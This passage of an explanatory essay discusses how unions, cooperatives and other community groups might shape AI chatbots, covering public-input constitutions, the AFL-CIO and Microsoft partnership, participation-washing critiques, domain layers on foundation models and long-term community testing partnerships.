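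Training can also fail when people start using a model in a new way. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why it did not carry over to tasks where the model could act on its own. A cooperative that discussed what a chatbot should say may find that the newer version can file a complaint on a worker's behalf. Its members would probably want the model to ask first, but their rule does not mention filing anything.

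Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalize much better than others, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice.

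Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The union can therefore see whether a chatbot gives the advice its members wanted, but may struggle to tell whether the model has learned the reason behind that advice. The best check an outsider has is to test the chatbot in many different situations.

### The next model

Public input from an experiment has reached a product at least once. The model that Huang and colleagues trained on the public's principles was experimental, but in March 2024 Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle from that project, encouraging respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. A survey company recruited the participants, so this isn't evidence that a community organization's input has reached a product.

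The influence of community input is also hard to follow over time. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles for Claude with a long document that explains its reasoning. The change may help Claude apply the ideas to new situations, but makes it harder to tell what became of any one principle. A public record of where each passage came from, and what happened to it in the next edition, would let a disability group, for example, check whether its input was kept.

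OpenAI also revises its rules. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a process for changing individual elements of the Spec as the company learns from use and feedback. This process makes it easier for the cooperative to get a rule added, but also for someone else to remove it later.

Some kinds of input stay useful longer than others. Rankings of answers go out of date quickly because they concern what a particular model wrote. In OpenAI's survey, one of the four answers came from GPT-4o, and the company had generated the comparison answers before it introduced a new approach to safety training. Written reasons are easier to reuse. An evaluation set may stay useful longest, since an organization can put the same questions to every new model and notice when the advice gets worse.

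### The AFL-CIO and Microsoft

A large organization might have more influence than a farmworkers' cooperative. The AFL-CIO is a federation of 65 American unions that represent 15 million workers. In December 2023, it formed a partnership with Microsoft to teach labour leaders and workers about AI, bring workers' views and expertise into its development, and help shape policy that supports workers (Microsoft, 2023).

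GeekWire's *Unions finally get a foot in the door at Microsoft* reports that leaders of unions for teachers, nurses, electrical workers and entertainment professionals met Microsoft executives in 2024 for a two-day summit at the company's headquarters. It also reports that Microsoft had pledged to incorporate feedback from unions and their members into AI development.

The results described since then mainly concern training and policy. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, told Brady (2026) in *Can unions power the AI economy?* that the partners now work together on training and on policies for responsible AI. Shuler wants companies to "get workers in the lab", but the article does not name any product that Microsoft changed on the unions' advice. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers, an AFL-CIO member, announced a related project, a $23 million academy to train teachers to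 use AI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for it.

Training may well be valuable to union members. But it mostly passes knowledge from the companies to the workers, and the partnership's second goal requires workers to pass knowledge to the companies. Microsoft may have changed products after talking to unions without publicizing it. A yearly list of what the unions asked for and what the company did would show whether it had, and would help union members judge their own leaders.

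Unions can sometimes get firmer commitments from employers than from developers. Under the 2023 agreement between Hollywood writers and studios, for example, a studio cannot require a writer to use AI. The agreement doesn't change any model, but the writers can enforce it.

### The charge of participation-washing

Critics suspect that some consultations serve mainly to improve a company's reputation. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn the field against "participation-washing" and distinguish three kinds of participation:

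- *Participation as work* includes labelling images or solving the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. People often do it without pay, and sometimes without knowing that they are helping to train an AI system.
- *Participation as consultation* means asking people for their views during a short project. City planners, for instance, may hold a workshop because the rules require one, then ignore what residents say.
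- *Participation as justice* means a long-term partnership that benefits everyone involved.

Sloane and colleagues doubt that technology companies can achieve the third kind, because these companies make money by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost, while a partnership needs continuing work in each place. They recommend asking people for consent and paying them for work, designing each consultation for its setting, and keeping a public database of failed participation projects.

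A lack of results is not enough to support a charge of participation-washing. A developer may reject advice for a good reason, or accept it and fail to train the model to follow it. A consultation without formal power can still produce results, as Claude's reminder tool shows. The charge is strongest when a company had made its decision before the consultation, or when it advertises the consultation but won't explain what it did with the answers.

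OpenAI's survey meets that standard fairly well. The company published the data along with the main proposals it rejected. But it chose the prompts, so participants could not raise a subject it had left out, and it promised them nothing in advance. Outsiders have much less information with which to judge the AFL-CIO partnership.

### Is a general-purpose model too far from any community?

Even a sincere developer might be unable to give communities much influence over a model that everyone uses. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many uses. The paper describes a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much any affected community can shape such a model.

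They give two reasons for the ceiling. The first is that a few large organizations, mostly companies, control the models and have little incentive to share that control. A company that sets up a community board also gives its critics a platform. The second is that local knowledge is about particular situations, while the developer wants rules that apply everywhere. A high-school teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in their own classroom, but that knowledge helps much less in deciding whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to state its intentions clearly.

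In their view, making models open would not remove the ceiling, because only a few institutions can afford to build and run one. Every community would still have to compete for the attention of the same few developers.

Suresh and colleagues propose adding two layers on top of the general model, which they call the *foundation*. The first, the *subfloor*, serves one domain, such as health care or journalism. It might include shared data, tests, rules or an adapted model, and a union, charity or local government could own it. The second, the *surface*, is a particular product, such as one clinic's chatbot. The people it affects help decide how it should work and whether to have it at all.

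One hypothetical example is software that listens to medical appointments and writes notes. A patient group in a mainly Black community could collect recordings of African American English and ask Black midwives which errors would be most dangerous. A group for Asian immigrants could do the same for other accents and for mental health. Together they could adapt and test a shared speech model. Each clinic could then decide whether to use it without repeating all that work.

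In another example, a journalists' union pools its members' articles and negotiates payment from the companies that train on them. Here the domain layer also influences the general model, because a developer can ignore one journalist more easily than an entire profession.

Unions and legal-aid charities for farmworkers could jointly maintain a set of tests and a guide to wage claims, housing and retaliation. A charity could build a chatbot using these, and the cooperative's rule would apply to that chatbot even if no AI company adopted the rule. The charity could also take the chatbot offline if it gave dangerous advice.

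But many workers will ask the general chatbot already on their phone, and the charity's rules won't apply to its answers. The adapted model would also inherit weaknesses from the general one, as Suresh and colleagues acknowledge. They also raise the problem of responsibility. If the charity's chatbot harms someone, the charity, the groups that maintain the tests and the company that built the general model could each blame the others. A domain layer that grows very large may also become as remote from its members as the developer was.

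Community input can probably change a model more on some questions than on others. The experimental Claude model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the standard one, which suggests that ordinary people can influence a general-purpose model in broad ways. The argument for community input is stronger for local advice, because no constitution can include everything that every community knows, but a general model could use a guide to a particular domain. For example, a developer could let Claude or ChatGPT consult the unions' guide whenever a user asks about unpaid farm wages, and the unions could update it without the developer having to retrain the model.

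### Committing in advance

A developer that wants to keep its veto can still promise to respond to the input it receives. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region created a permanent system of citizens' assemblies in 2019. The parliament can reject the assemblies' recommendations, but it has to discuss them and give reasons for any it rejects.

Promising participants too much can be worse than promising them a little. France asked 150 citizens chosen by lottery for measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and President Macron said their proposals would go forward "without filter". They made 149 proposals, of which Macron rejected three and the government weakened others. In 2021, the members graded how the government had treated their proposals, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

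Before the cooperative meets, an AI developer could tell it which document or test its advice might change, what the company has already ruled out, and when the company will reply. Members could then decide whether the meeting was worth attending. Participants in Groves and colleagues' study mostly wanted regulation to encourage participation, though one warned that companies would look for ways around it. A duty to publish a response would be fairly hard to evade, because anyone could check whether the company had published one.

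The promise should also include a test of the finished model. The cooperative could judge the old and new models' answers to the same secret questions, without knowing which model wrote which. Newer models tend to improve at everything, so some of the improvement may not come from the cooperative's advice. If the share of acceptable answers rises from 50% to 70%, but the share for similar questions about tenants' rights rises from 50% to 65% with no input from tenants, the advice probably explains only about five of the 20 points. The developer could get firmer evidence by training two versions of a small model, one with the advice and one without, as Anthropic did with the public constitution.

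### Long-term partnerships

Models change several times a year, so a response to one meeting soon goes out of date. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers work with online communities over long periods, with members as partners in testing and improving models. It defines an online community as people who gather around a shared identity and norms. This includes the players of Foldit, a game in which volunteers help with research on proteins, but not the users of ChatGPT.

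Under the proposal, researchers would start from material the community has already written, so members don't have to answer the same questions again. They would treat members' discussions of real decisions as feedback, instead of asking each person to rank answers alone. They would also watch for changes in understanding that spread through the community, because people often revise their standards after seeing what a model does. For example, a farmworkers' group might ask for complete legal information, then find that nobody reads to the end of the answers.

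Wikipedia is the best existing example. Its editors have selected data, built models and checked results for programs that judge the quality of edits. They can see the programs' mistakes in their everyday work and discuss them in their usual forums. But these programs only judge edits on Wikipedia. Zent and colleagues argue for the approach but have not shown that a community could influence a general-purpose chatbot this way.

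They also warn against treating communities merely as convenient places for experiments. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, researchers secretly posted comments written by language models. The moderators learned of it only afterwards and complained to the researchers' university.

A union or charity could adapt the idea with a members' forum and a small group that tests each new model. This would reach fewer people than a large website, but discussing the answers at meetings could include workers who never post online. It would need steady funding, because many AI projects with community groups end before anyone uses the results. It would also need a long-term contact at the developer who remembers the members' earlier feedback.
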